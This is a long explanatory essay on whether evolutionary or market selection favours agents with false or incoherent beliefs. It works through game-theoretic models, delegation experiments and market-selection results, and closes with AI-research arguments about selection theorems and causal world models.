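| Fixed belief, answers the third action with the third | at most 0.20 | at most 0.40 | at most 0.30 |

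An agent with a fixed belief can't adapt to the game, so it must respond to its opponent's third action the same way in both games. Whatever that response is, there is an equilibrium in which the agent earns less on average than an accurate agent. The last three rows show the most it can earn on average in these equilibria.

The agent with two illusions adapts by learning from how often its actions succeed. Its belief for game A is that the second action succeeds 30 per cent of the time. If it acts on that belief in game B, its accurate opponent replies with the third action, and the agent succeeds only 14 per cent of the time. Its other belief predicts exactly that rate, so the agent adopts it and switches to the first action, which succeeds half the time. Both beliefs are false, but the agent ends up with the one that works better in the current game.

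He and Libgober's first theorem generalises the example. Suppose there are finitely many games and actions, accurate residents earn less than a Stackelberg leader would in at least one game, and agents can tell the games apart from the results. Then some misspecified model can invade, however often each game occurs. If a second condition also holds, roughly that the games call for sufficiently different behaviour, there are some frequencies of the games at which no single-belief model can reliably invade, so an invader needs to be able to learn. If the games are nearly alike, a fixed error is enough. For example, a firm that believed the figure was 50 cents would still beat accurate firms if the true figure were sometimes 1 euro and sometimes 1.001.

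The theorem shows that a successful wrong model exists, but He and Libgober construct that model from full knowledge of the games and of how opponents with accurate models reply. They acknowledge that their framework does not explain which errors arise.

If agents can't recognise their opponent's group, the advantage disappears for the same reason it did for hidden optimists, at least when there is a single game and agents know what their opponents do.

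### Weak when rare, strong when common

An agent's data depend on whom it meets, so the same wrong model can lead to different beliefs in different populations. He and Libgober show this with an investment game. Two partners each invest 1 or 2 units, and the return on each unit equals their total investment, apart from random variation. A partner who invests 2 also pays a fixed cost, here 5.5. Two partners who invest 1 each earn 2, and two who invest 2 each earn 2.5. If only one invests 2, that partner earns 0.5 and the other earns 3. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma, and agents with an accurate model invest 1.

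Agents with the wrong model believe that the return is some multiple of total investment, minus 6, and they estimate the multiple from their results. The true multiple is 1 and nothing is subtracted, so their estimate is always too high. When these agents are rare, they mostly meet accurate agents. They invest 2 and their partner invests 1, so the true return is 3. An estimate of 3 fits this return, because 3 times 3 minus 6 is 3. This estimate makes a large investment look worthwhile even when the partner invests little, so accurate agents exploit them.

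When biased agents are common, they mostly meet each other, so the total is 4 and their estimate falls to 2.5. A large investment then looks worthwhile to them if their partner also invests 2, but not if the partner invests 1. So they cooperate with each other and no longer let accurate agents exploit them.

| Meeting | Payoff when accurate agents are common | Payoff when the wrong model is common |
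|---|---|---|
| Accurate agent with its own kind | 2 | 2 |
| Accurate agent with a wrong one | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong agent with an accurate one | 0.5 | 2 |
| Wrong agent with its own kind | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The wrong model wins when it is common, even though accurate agents, when they are common, earn more than its holders against either kind of opponent. He and Libgober call this a stability reversal. A biologist who measured payoffs only when accurate agents were common might conclude, incorrectly, that the wrong model would lose at any population share. He and Libgober prove that a reversal can't happen between two single-belief models, whose holders act the same way whatever the population mix. It also can't happen if holders of the wrong model believe that their best action never depends on what their opponent does.

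In this example, if the random variation follows a bell curve, there is an equilibrium in which the wrong agents avoid exploitation once they make up more than three sevenths of the population. Selection would not raise them to that share from a small one, so they would need luck, migration or a separate community in which to grow.

### Coarse reasoning in the centipede game

The agents in the examples so far were wrong about the game, but He and Libgober also study agents who know the game and misjudge their opponents. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to continue or stop. Continuing raises their joint payoff, but a player who continues loses something if the other stops on the next move. Players with accurate beliefs reason backwards from the last move. Whoever moves last will stop, so the other player should stop just before that. The same reasoning applies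 to every earlier move, so the first player stops at once and both earn nothing.

In coarse reasoning, which Philippe Jehiel introduced in 2005, a player assumes that its opponent is equally likely to stop at every turn. Suppose the game has six turns, continuing adds 2 to the joint payoff, and a player whose opponent then stops gets 3 less than if it had stopped first. The coarse reasoner's opponent continues twice and stops at its third and last turn, so the coarse reasoner puts the chance of stopping at one in three on every turn. It continues because it sees a two-thirds chance of gaining 2 and a one-third chance of losing 3.

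If each agent is equally likely to move first or second, they earn on average:

| Type of agent | Meets an accurate agent | Meets a coarse reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0 | 6.5 |
| Coarse reasoner | 2.5 | 5 |

Each type earns more than the other when it is rare, so the two coexist. The population is stable when 62.5 per cent are coarse reasoners, and this share rises with the length of the game and with the gain from continuing.

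This prediction applies to the equilibrium with the most cooperation. In others, coarse reasoners stop at once and never learn that their opponents would have continued. The error is also much easier to notice than the firm's. A coarse reasoner that moves first always sees its opponent stop at the same turn, yet believes that the opponent might stop at any turn. It persists in the error only because its model cannot represent the pattern.

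Coarse reasoning does not survive in the dollar game. The joint payoff also grows in this game, but a player gets nothing if the other stops, so one player can gain only at the other's expense. In the corresponding equilibrium, accurate agents earn more than coarse reasoners, whatever share of the population each group makes up.

### Learners without opponents

The firm that underestimated its effect on the price gained because its rival cut back. Suppose instead it has no rival, and the price is 14 euros minus 1 euro for each unit it makes. With the correct belief, it would make 6 units and earn 36 euros. If it believes that each unit lowers the price by only 50 cents, it makes 8 units and sells them for 6 euros each. It then infers a starting price of 10 euros, so its price forecast is again right, but it earns only 32 euros. The firm's error survives learning from data with or without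 a rival, but selection removes it when there is no rival.

The earlier version of He and Libgober's paper shows that in single-agent problems, correctly specified agents do at least as well in the long run as misspecified ones, unless the data fail to identify the truth. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) proves a similar result for a class of decision problems that unfold over time.

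Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023), in *Which misspecifications persist?*, study agents who learn from the previous generation's data. Models that lead to better actions spread. They find that an equilibrium with a wrong model can resist a mutation to a better-fitting model for a while, if the better-fitting model leads to worse actions.

For example, suppose all farmers in a valley plant barley, which yields 5 tonnes. Their model predicts 3.5 tonnes for barley and 3 for wheat. A new model correctly predicts 5 tonnes for barley but predicts 6 for wheat, which would yield only 4. The new model fits the valley's records better because they cover only barley. Farmers who adopt it switch to wheat and earn less, so the old model survives even though its barley forecast is too low every year.

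Some errors matter only while the agent is learning. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2024), in *Welfare Comparisons for Biased Learning*, call one bias more harmful than another if it leads to lower expected payoffs in every decision problem. They rank biases in agents who receive a stream of signals, using an index of how fast beliefs converge. By this ranking, some large biases are less harmful than some vanishingly small ones. The size of an error is therefore a poor guide to how strongly selection would act against it.

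### Rules other than Bayes' rule

All these agents update by Bayes' rule, which favours the belief that predicts best. When none of the available beliefs is true, that belief may not earn the most. According to He and Libgober, Filippo Massari and Jonny Newton showed in 2020 that other learning rules can earn higher material payoffs. In 2024, they showed that a rule designed for a combination of accuracy and payoff can improve both.

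The coin from earlier illustrates the first point. Suppose the agent can pay 55 cents for a bet that returns 1 euro if the coin lands heads, which is worth 60 cents on average. An agent that updates by Bayes' rule comes to believe that the coin is fair and refuses the bet. An agent that chose between its two beliefs by what each had earned would settle on an 80 per cent chance of heads, accept the bet, and gain an average of 5 cents a toss. But if the bet cost 70 cents, an agent with that belief would still accept and would lose an average of 10 cents a toss. An agent that chooses beliefs by their earnings therefore has to adjust them to the decisions it faces, whereas a true belief would work for all of them.

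### When survival depends on accuracy

*An Evolutionary Analysis of Narrative Selection* (Innocenti and Rozzi, 2026) models a market in which selection rewards accurate beliefs. Investors judge whether a firm is doing well. In each period it does well with probability q, and each investor receives a signal that is right with probability p. At regular intervals, the investors whose beliefs are furthest from q are the most likely to leave the market.

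Standard investors know p. The other four types don't, and they treat each signal as either more or less reliable than it is. Over-confident investors trust signals that support their current view and discount the rest, and under-confident investors do the opposite. Conformists choose whichever reading brings their belief closer to the market's average belief, and anti-conformists choose the other.

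In the simulations, conformists are the largest group in every setting. Standard investors do worse than their knowledge of p would suggest because they, like every other type, mistakenly treat successive signals as evidence about one fact, although the firm's performance varies from period to period. If q is 0.7, a standard investor sees mostly good signals and becomes certain that the firm is doing well, so its squared error approaches (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. An investor that stayed at 0.5 would have an error of only 0.04. Conformists do not become certain because they interpret signals in a way that keeps them near the average, which stays moderate. If the firm always does well (q = 1), certainty is correct and the standard investors' errors disappear, but conformists still make errors.

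The result depends on which types the model includes. An investor that counted its good signals and corrected for their unreliability would come ever closer to 0.7, but the model excludes this type. Innocenti and Rozzi also find that all five types survive, which is very likely in their model because an investor of a random type replaces each one that leaves. Selection favours conformity in this model because it helps offset an error that none of the agents can correct directly.

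### A second error can hide the first

Conformity plays a similar part in the model of Pin and Rozzi (2026), in *Misspecified beliefs and the evolution of peer pressure*. An agent's material payoff is C − (α − x)², where x is its effort, so the best effort is α. Other people's efforts have no effect on this payoff. Some agents believe that their best effort is α̂ instead of α. They may also want to do as their peers do, with a weight λ between 0 and 1. If their peers' average effort is E, they choose

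x = (1 − λ)α̂ + λE.

Selection acts on λ among agents who share the same false belief. If α lies between α̂ and E, the weight that survives is

λ* = (α̂ − α)/(α̂ − E),

which makes their effort exactly α.

Pin and Rozzi give an example with two groups whose best efforts are 10 and 12, but whose misinformed members think they are 5 and 15, respectively. If everyone has equally many peers in each group, the average effort is 11. To make the right effort, misinformed members of the first group must then put a weight of 5/6 on conformity, and those of the second 3/4. With these weights everyone makes the right effort, so Pin and Rozzi conclude that the results never contradict the false beliefs.

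This conclusion also requires misinformed members of the first group to overestimate C by 5. They expect to lose a total of 5 by missing their supposed best effort and differing from their peers, but they actually earn the full C. The model allows this mistake, but an agent who knew C would notice that its payoff was 5 higher than expected.

The false belief also gives no advantage here, because accurate agents ignore their peers and earn C as well. If observing peers reduced an agent's payoff at all, accurate agents would avoid that loss and earn more. If α does not lie between α̂ and E, even the best weight on conformity generally leads an agent with the false belief to choose the wrong effort, and it may then discover the mistake from its results.

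### Which errors the data removes and which it leaves

Data can correct an error only if the error leads to wrong predictions about something the agent observes and the agent's model contains a better alternative. Optimism in the linear example leads to such wrong predictions in every round, so an agent able to revise its estimate of α would soon lose the bias and the extra earnings it brought.

But even after learning has removed the optimism, another error can produce the same behaviour. With α = 1 and b = 1/2, suppose an agent believes that each unit of its own effort lowers its return by 0.875, when the true figure is 1, and that it learns α from its results. Against a realist it chooses 0.4286 and earns 0.1607, exactly like the best optimist. It estimates α at 0.946, and with that estimate its predictions match its returns. Because the estimate is too low, a survey of beliefs about α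 would classify the agent as a pessimist.

The agent doesn't notice its error because efforts stay the same from round to round, and many combinations of α and the effect of effort fit a single repeated observation. It could tell these combinations apart by experimenting. For example, the firm that believed each unit lowers the price by 50 cents would find evidence against that belief if it made 5 units for a while instead of 6. If its rival stayed at 3 units, the price would average 6 euros, not the 5.50 the firm would expect. If the rival adjusted to 3.5 units, the price would average 5.50, not 5.25.

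The illusion of control is harder to refute. A firm with that belief expects a price of 5.50 euros when it makes 5 units, and it gets that price once its rival has adjusted, even though it is wrong about why the price changes. Only an experiment too quick for the rival to respond to, or a meeting with another firm under the same illusion, would expose the error.

Even then, an agent in He and Libgober's framework would keep its model because it can't consider any other. Other economists let agents abandon a model that fits badly. He and Libgober think it plausible that some filter removes obvious errors before selection can reward them. Such a filter would catch the optimist, whose earnings fall short in every round, and probably the coarse reasoner too. It would be much less likely to catch a firm that predicts its prices correctly but doesn't realise how much they depend on its rival.

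## Has the mechanism been observed?

The optimist, the retaliator and the overconfident trader are all agents in models. A real agent would gain from a bias in the same way only if its opponents could tell that it had unusual aims or beliefs and responded in a way that benefited it. Surveys of overconfident entrepreneurs can't establish either condition, because overconfidence could have many causes.

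Experiments on delegation test how opponents respond to a player's distorted payoff. The experimenter writes the distorted payoff into the player's contract, shows it to a rival, and records what the rival does.

### Managers with a sales bonus

Huck, Müller and Normann (2004), in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, had 72 students in Berlin play the owners and managers of firms. Two firms sold the same product at a price of 60 minus their total output, which is the fishing example with every amount multiplied by five. At the start of each year, each owner chose one of two contracts. One paid the manager a share of profit, and the other added a sales bonus, which gave the manager the same incentives as believing the price was 12 points higher than it was. Both owners and both managers saw the chosen contracts, and each manager then chose to produce 16, 20, 24 or 28 units.

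If only one owner pays the bonus, theory predicts that this owner's manager will produce 28 units and the rival will cut back to 16. The paying owner's profit then rises from 400 points to about 450. If both pay it, each firm makes 24 units and earns less than 300 points. Each owner should still pay the bonus, because it raises their profit by about 12 per cent whatever the other does.

The students played for 15 years in three versions of the market. The table shows how often owners paid the bonus and what managers produced when only one of them had the bonus.

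| Version | Owners' choices that included the bonus | Output with the bonus | Rival's output without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 100% | 28 | 16 |
| Same rival throughout, four output decisions a year | 18% | 24.3 | 23.0 |
| New rival each year, four output decisions a year | 16% | 23.9 | 21.5 |
| New rival each year, one output decision a year | 27% | 26.3 | 20.6 |

When the rival firm produced 24.3 units, a manager who wanted only to maximise profit would have produced about 18, but the students produced 23. Among firms with fixed rivals, an owner who was the only one to pay the bonus earned 293 points on average. Given how managers behaved, owners in all three versions earned more by not paying the bonus, whatever the other owner did.

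Huck and colleagues consider whether the owners were cooperating to avoid a price war. But cooperation usually declines over time in such experiments, and here the bonus became rarer in the two versions with four decisions a year. They conclude that managers without the bonus punished managers who had it, perhaps because people dislike earning less than a rival. Each version had only 12 owners, and in the versions with changing rivals they formed only three separate groups, though the pattern is the same in all three.

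The theory's calculation assumes an unbiased opponent, but human opponents have dispositions of their own. A wish to punish aggressive rivals, like the retaliator's wish to punish low offers, can cancel the gain from aggression. In earlier markets where one firm chose its output first, the second firm sometimes produced more when the first did. Against such an opponent, the sign rule for optimism and pessimism would favour a manager who held back. The Berlin owners had no contract that would have made a manager hold back, so the experiment tested only one distortion and does not show whether another would have been profitable.

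### Competitive and cooperative contracts

Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, gave owners a wider choice. In their experiment with 180 subjects in Tilburg, each owner, or principal, sets a weight λ between 0 and 2 for an agent. The agent's payoff is λ times its own principal's earnings plus (1 − λ) times the other principal's. At λ = 1 the agent shares its principal's aims, above 1 it is spiteful towards the other principal, and below 1 it is altruistic. The agents see both weights and then choose their inputs, which are strategic substitutes in five of the ten sessions and complements in the other five.

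Theory predicts a weight of 1.4 with substitutes and 0.6 with complements. Selection produces the same degrees of spite and altruism in the linear example when b is 0.8 and −0.8, respectively. The experiment therefore tests the same distortions as the evolutionary model, although its participants choose them deliberately.

With substitutes, the principals' average weight was 1.38, very close to the prediction. With complements it was 1.19, so on average principals made their agents slightly spiteful, although the theory predicts that they would make them altruistic. Weights above 1 made up 74 per cent of choices with substitutes and nearly 60 per cent with complements. The average weight was higher with substitutes, as predicted, and the difference was statistically significant. A general taste for competition could explain why both averages are above 1, but not why they differ. *Delegation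 with strategic complements and substitutes* (2025), the published version, reports the same pattern.

The indirect effect can be measured by how much the other side's agent changed its input when a principal raised its weight. The table compares Potters and Yang's estimates with the responses their model implies at the average weights.

| Effect of raising λ by 1 | Substitutes, model | Substitutes, observed | Complements, model | Complements, observed |
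|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the principal's own agent | +1.28 | +1.40 | −1.94 | −2.54 |
| On the rival's agent | −0.37 | −0.11 | −0.65 | −0.48 |

In this experiment, agents responded to their own contracts at least as strongly as the model predicts. Their rivals also responded in the predicted direction, so the indirect effect was present, but with substitutes it was less than a third of the predicted size.

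Potters and Yang calculate which weights would have been best given how agents actually behaved. With substitutes, the best weight was 1.16, but principals chose 1.38 on average, distorting their agents' aims more than twice as much as was most profitable. By the same estimates, a principal whose rival chose 1.38 would have earned about 0.6 per cent more with a neutral agent than by matching that weight. Subjects would have had trouble noticing such a small difference. Even in theory, a weight of 1.4 adds only 2 to 3 per cent to a principal's earnings, far less than the sales bonus should have added in Berlin.

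With complements, the best weight was 1.10. Agents already chose higher inputs than their contracts gave them reason to (7.3 on average, against a predicted 6.6), so principals had no need to make them more cooperative. Principals still averaged only 45 points, about what they would have earned with neutral agents. Two principals with the predicted altruistic agents would have earned 67 each.

Other market experiments have produced conflicting results on whether managers respond to contracts at all. Barreda-Tarrazona, Georgantzís and colleagues (2012), in *Managerial compensation contracts in quantity-setting duopoly*, found that output responded to contract terms. Owners also chose pay based on relative performance more often than pay based on profit and revenue, as the model predicted. But *Strategic delegation in experimental duopolies with endogenous incentive contracts* reports that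 output responded neither to the type of contract nor to its terms, and suggests that the theory neglects fairness.

Du, Ye and Heywood (2013), in *Strategic delegation in an experimental mixed duopoly*, studied a private firm competing with a public one whose owner wants to maximise welfare. Both kinds of owner rewarded sales about as much as theory predicts, but only under some conditions, one of which was that a robot played the manager. This suggests that owners can find the profitable distortion when the manager's behaviour is predictable, so the theory's weaker assumption seems to be the one about how people respond.

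### Bargaining through someone else

A delegate can help a bargainer for reasons other than commitment. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic delegation*, let players of the ultimatum game use delegates. Proposers got a larger share when a delegate made the offer, whether they chose to use one or had to, even though the delegate could not serve as a commitment device. *Delegated Trust* (Fershtman, 2007) offers two explanations. Responders may be more willing to accept a low offer from a third party, and they may be reluctant to refuse it because refusing would also punish the delegate. A player's gain from using a delegate therefore does not by itself show that Schelling's mechanism was at work.

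The result for responders is closer to the theory. Responders who used a delegate ended up with a smaller share when proposers couldn't observe the arrangement. The retaliator in the 10-euro game likewise gained only when proposers knew its type. In this experiment, though, delegation hurt the responder because proposers expected the typical delegate to accept tough offers.

Fershtman later ran a trust game with students in Tel Aviv. A sender has 100 points and can pass any part of them to a receiver. The amount passed triples, and the receiver decides how much to send back. In another version, an agent who is paid a fixed amount makes that decision for the receiver. Agents returned 56 per cent of the tripled amount on average, while receivers who decided for themselves returned 25 per cent.

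Senders could have profited by trusting the agents more. They passed on 64 points on average when an agent decided and 51 when the receiver did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With only 15 groups in one version and 10 in the other, the experiment could easily have been too small to detect a real response. But it shows that people with different aims can behave very differently without their partners clearly adjusting to them.

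Some people also fail to use a commitment that would work. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), responders could bind themselves in advance to refuse certain offers. This gives a responder the same power as a proposer in an ordinary ultimatum game, who could demand nearly everything. Responders used this power less than theory predicts, and they demanded less than proposers do in the ordinary game. The greedy type that refuses anything below 9 euros would do well in theory, but few people seem willing to act this way even when they can.

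### When executives' pay became public

Real companies provide some evidence that visibility matters. In 2006, the United States began requiring listed companies to publish more detail about how they pay their executives. If a contract can influence rivals only when those rivals know about it, the new rule should have given companies more reason to distort their executives' incentives.

*Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment* (Bloomfield, 2021) found that, after the new rule, companies with large market shares added revenue-based pay to their chief executives' contracts in industries where firms compete on quantity, as in the Berlin market. Competition in their markets also became more aggressive, with higher spending on production and lower margins. Potters and Yang report that an earlier version of the study found no such change in industries where firms compete on price.

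This pattern is hard to explain if the bonuses served only to motivate executives, because a company can do that without publishing the contract. Theory also predicts lower margins when several rivals all hire aggressive managers. But pay and competition changed together, and both changes could have had other causes. Potters and Yang note more generally that pay and competition may each affect the other, which makes such field data difficult to interpret. Because the companies chose these incentives on purpose, the study supports Schelling's idea of deliberate commitment more directly than it supports the evolution of bias.

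### How well would people have to read each other?

A published contract is much easier to read than a stranger's temper or confidence. The experimenters tell the rivals what the manager's aims are, so the market experiments cannot show whether people recognise such aims in ordinary life. Robert Frank's argument about emotions depends on people having this ability.

In the 10-euro bargaining game, we can calculate how accurate proposers would need to be for retaliators to earn more than opportunists as responders. If a proposer identifies either type correctly with probability q and acts on that impression, a retaliator gets 5 euros when recognised and nothing otherwise, because it refuses the low offer. Its average is 5q. An opportunist gets 2 euros when recognised and 5 when mistaken for a retaliator, an average of 5 − 3q. Retaliators therefore earn more if q is above 62.5 per cent.

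That standard is not very demanding, but proposers also need a reason to act on their impressions. When retaliators are rare, most responders who look like retaliators are opportunists the proposer has misjudged.

| Share of retaliators in the population | Accuracy needed before a proposer raises its offer |
|---|---|
| 30% | 58% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 1% | 98% |

If strangers in an experiment predicted each other's behaviour somewhat better than chance, this would show that an established disposition could gain from being visible, but not how it first became common. For it to become common, people would have to recognise it almost without error while it was rare, or it would have to start in a small community where it was already frequent.

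### Selection was missing from the experiments

None of these studies shows a bias spreading because its holders earned more. In the market experiments, people study the payoffs and then choose distorted aims for someone else, and no traits are inherited.

The Berlin experiment came closest to selection, because owners could keep switching to whichever contract had earned them more. In the version with a new rival each year and four output decisions, seven of the 12 owners paid the sales bonus in the third year, and none did in the last five years. Among owners with a fixed rival, the number fell from four in the first year to one in the last. In the version with one output decision a year, it rose from one in the first year to four in the last, but Huck and colleagues found no statistically significant trend. In both versions with a clear trend, owners moved away from the sales bonus, although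 theory had predicted that it would take over.

A direct test would start with a mixed population, let earnings determine which types became more common, and leave opponents free to respond in their own way. In the simulations by Salahshour and Couzin and by DiGiovanni and colleagues, types spread according to their earnings, but the agents' replies to one another are programmed, so the simulations can show what follows if opponents respond as the theory assumes. The Berlin students answered an aggressive rival with far more output than would have maximised their profit, which is evidence that real opponents sometimes don't respond that way.

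## Do the results mean that selected agents hold false or incoherent world models?

If selection favours a biased type, as the theory predicts, that does not by itself show that the surviving agents hold false or incoherent world models. A world model is an agent's beliefs about how its situation works and what its own actions cause. These beliefs can be wrong without contradicting each other, and an agent with no false beliefs can behave exactly like the surviving type.

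### An agent can be wrong without contradicting itself

An agent is coherent if its beliefs and preferences fit one probability function and one utility function. Incoherent agents can lose money whatever happens. For example, an incoherent agent might pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns 1 euro if it rains tomorrow, and 60 cents for another that returns 1 euro if it doesn't. It spends 1.20 euros and gets 1 euro back, so it loses 20 cents whether or not it rains.

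The optimistic fishing crew, by contrast, believes that the hourly catch starts at 14 kilos when it really starts at 12. It will pay up to 14 euros for a ticket that returns 1 euro per kilo of the true starting catch, and it will get back 12. The seller gains only because the crew is mistaken. If the true figure were 15 kilos, a seller who charged 14 euros would lose a euro.

All the types that Heifetz and colleagues study are coherent in this sense. They point out that their formula, material payoff plus a disposition, can represent any utility function that equals the material payoff when the type is zero. Altruists, optimists and status seekers each maximise one such function under one set of beliefs. The types that Dekel and colleagues allow are coherent too, however odd their preferences. Neither model includes agents with circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C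 to A.

The models therefore can't show that selection produces incoherence. They can't show that selection removes it either, because there is none to remove.

### Two estimates of one quantity

An agent's world model could become incoherent if its bias varied with the situation. In the models so far, a crew that is optimistic on a shared lake is just as optimistic when it fishes alone, where the bias only reduces its catch. Suppose crews spend half their outings on a shared lake where types are visible and half alone on a private pond, and the hourly catch starts at 12 kilos in both places. If each crew has a single estimate for both places, the surviving type overrates the starting catch by 1.26 kilos. Now suppose a crew enters that overrates it by 2.4 kilos on the lake but estimates it correctly on the pond.

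| Crew | Catch on the lake | Catch on the pond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate, 1.26 too high | 14.0 | 35.6 | 24.8 |
| Two estimates, 2.4 too high and correct | 14.4 | 36.0 | 25.2 |

The rival crew on the lake has one estimate in both rows. The newcomer catches nearly 2 per cent more, so selection favours it.

If the starting catch depends on one fact, such as the crew's skill with its nets, the newcomer crew holds two estimates of the same quantity. A trader can exploit this with the ticket that pays 1 euro per kilo, which the crew will sell for 12.10 euros on the pond and buy back for 14.30 euros on the lake. The crew loses 2.20 euros whatever the true figure is, so the trader doesn't need to know it. If fish sell for 1 euro a kilo, one such trade cancels the crew's gain from its second estimate over five outings.

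Selection therefore removes the second estimate only if others exploit it often enough. They could do this through a trade that doesn't look like a bet. For example, the crew might rent out its nets on terms that reflect one estimate and rent them back on terms that reflect the other. Where such trades are rare, selection will favour the incoherent crew over the consistent one.

The economics paper *Priors and desires* models beliefs that shift in a similar way. News about an event's consequences can change how likely an agent thinks the event is, even if the news is not evidence of its likelihood. A harsher punishment may then encourage crime, for instance by making offenders more confident that they won't get caught.

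A crew may also fish longer on the lake simply because it enjoys fishing more when a rival is watching. It does not contradict itself, because it estimates 12 kilos and puts the same price on the ticket in both places.

### A false belief or a taste for the water

The same ambiguity affects the claim that selection favours false beliefs. If selection acts only on what a crew does on the lake and how much fish it lands, it can't distinguish a crew that overestimates its catch by 2 kilos an hour from a crew that values the pleasure of each hour's fishing at 2 kilos of fish.

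Heifetz and colleagues leave it fairly open how to interpret the bias, even in their optimists. It might be an inborn psychological tendency, or it might arise because agents start from different prior beliefs or process information incorrectly. So we can't infer what agents believe just from knowing which type spread.

We could find out by giving the crews another task that uses the same belief. Suppose that each morning a crew promises a restaurant the catch it expects that day, and pays 20 cents for each kilo it fails to deliver. Fish are worth 1 euro a kilo, and the rival is accurate and knows the crew's type.

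| Crew | Hours | Promised catch | Actual catch | Earnings after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, no taste for the water | 4 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Overrates the catch | 5⅓ | 28.4 | 17.8 | 15.6 |
| Enjoys the water | 5⅓ | 17.8 | 17.8 | 17.8 |

The crew with the false belief and the crew with the unusual taste both gain on the lake, but only the first makes a promise it can't keep. If the penalty is more than about 17 cents a kilo, that crew loses more than it gains from its false belief, while the crew with the unusual taste still profits.

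Bets can also distinguish the two crews. The one that enjoys the water will pay 12 euros for the ticket on the starting catch, and the mistaken one will pay 14. The statistician Leonard Savage proved more generally that if an agent's preferences among all possible actions obey certain rules of consistency, they determine both its probabilities and its utilities. This works only if a given prize is worth the same to the agent in every state of the world. A crew that valued money more when fish were plentiful might pay 14 euros for the ticket without expecting a larger catch.

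The mistaken crew could avoid the penalty by using a correct estimate for its promises and a false one for its fishing. But then it would have to store both estimates and recognise when to use each, and others could exploit it with the trades that work against anyone who holds two estimates of one quantity. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' simulations, a small penalty for each stored number changed which agents won.

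If a belief has many uses, and crews with the taste and crews with the false belief can both enter the population, selection should generally favour the taste. But a crew that always enjoys the water will also fish too long on its private pond. A crew that only enjoys fishing against rivals avoids this problem. These comparisons assume that all the variants occur, since selection can only act on variants that exist.

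A crew with accurate beliefs that can visibly commit to its hours does as well as one with the best false belief, so an agent may need neither a false belief nor a special taste. False beliefs are valuable in these models because the agents have no other way to commit themselves.

### Markets that remove poor forecasters

Other researchers have argued that selection favours accuracy. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, studies traders who choose how much to save. Among traders who discount the future at the same rate, those who predict accurately prosper most, and the market drives out the rest.

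For example, two traders start with equal wealth and bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. One knows this, and the other thinks the coin is fair. Each divides its stake between heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them. The ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the other's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, each time the coin lands heads, and by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, each time it lands tails. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the accurate trader is 7.5 times as rich as the other, and after 180 heads in 300 tosses, 420 times as rich.

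The condition about discounting matters. If the accurate trader consumes 5 per cent of its wealth before each toss and the other consumes 1 per cent, the accurate trader has about an eighth of the other's wealth after 100 tosses.

The losing trader is coherent, since it assigns one probability to heads and bets accordingly, but it still loses its money. Blume and Easley add that in markets of this kind, a trader's attitude to risk does not affect its survival.

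Heifetz and colleagues' result is compatible with Sandroni's, although they present the two as a contrast. Sandroni's traders respond to market prices, so unlike the fishing crews, they gain nothing from others knowing what they believe. Traders large enough to influence each other's orders are more like the crews, which is why Kyle and Wang found that overconfidence can be profitable in a market with only two informed traders.

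A market may select the most accurate trader and still produce inaccurate prices. Suppose a coin has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads, but one trader thinks the chance is 50 per cent and another thinks it is 70 per cent. While they are equally rich, a ticket that pays 1 euro for heads costs 60 cents, which is exactly right. But the first trader's forecasts fit the results slightly better, so after 600 heads in 1,000 tosses it is nearly 12 times as rich as the other, and the price has fallen to about 52 cents. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes this point about existing models of market selection, in which the market loses the benefit of opposite errors cancelling out. It then looks for conditions under which the benefit survives, by letting some agents' beliefs depend on the market consensus.

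### From unbeatable strategies to selected agents

*Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) proposes a broader research programme, which looks for theorems about what kinds of agent, including AI systems, will emerge from selection in a wide range of environments. The selection might be natural selection, the training of a machine-learning system, or competition for profit. The theorems should describe an agent's parts, such as its goals and world model, and how these parts connect with each other and with the environment.

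Wentworth's leading examples are the coherence theorems, which show that any undominated strategy is equivalent to maximising expected utility under some probability distribution. Other things being equal, we would expect selection to replace a dominated strategy, because some alternative does better.

These theorems don't require the probabilities to be true, so they allow for the optimistic crew, which maximises expected utility under a false belief. The difficulty for the programme is the inference that selection will remove dominated strategies. However long its rival fishes, a crew that overrates the catch by 2 kilos lands exactly 1 kilo less than an accurate crew would in its place. Its way of choosing hours is therefore dominated, but it still spreads, because the rival fishes 3⅓ hours when it faces this crew and four when it faces an accurate one.

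Wentworth notes that the coherence theorems assume an agent interacts with its environment only through the bets it accepts. That assumption fails here because a visible disposition also affects the agent's earnings through the opponent's knowledge of it.

The programme can accommodate such cases. In the comments on the post, Linda Linsefors describes a paper she wrote with three colleagues about learning algorithms in problems where the outcome depends on both the action an agent takes and the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. Wentworth agrees that the paper's results count as a selection theorem. By the same standard, so does Heifetz and colleagues' finding that biases survive in almost every smooth game, though it suggests that selection does not generally produce accurate maximisers.

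Wentworth concedes that neither the assumptions nor the conclusions of the coherence theorems quite suit real agents. In a review of *Selection Theorems*, a commenter called DragonGod points out that the coherence theorems assume preferences that never change, don't depend on how the agent reached its situation, and rank every pair of options. Neither people nor financial markets meet these conditions, although markets are hard to exploit.

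### What competence requires an agent to know

A more direct argument for accuracy comes from AI research. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that keeps making good decisions when its environment changes in many different ways must have learned an approximately correct model of what causes what.

The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose that taking an umbrella is worthwhile if the chance of rain is above 50 per cent. We tell the agent that a machine will make it rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is 30 per cent, an agent that decides correctly will start taking the umbrella when q exceeds 2/7. We can therefore calculate the natural chance of rain from the value of q at which the agent switches, without asking the agent or looking at the weather. Richens and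 Everitt use many such switches to reconstruct the whole network of causes that affect the agent's payoff.

If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model has small errors. The theorem applies to almost all decision problems of its kind (the exceptions have measure zero), but it covers only problems with a single decision that does not influence the environment.

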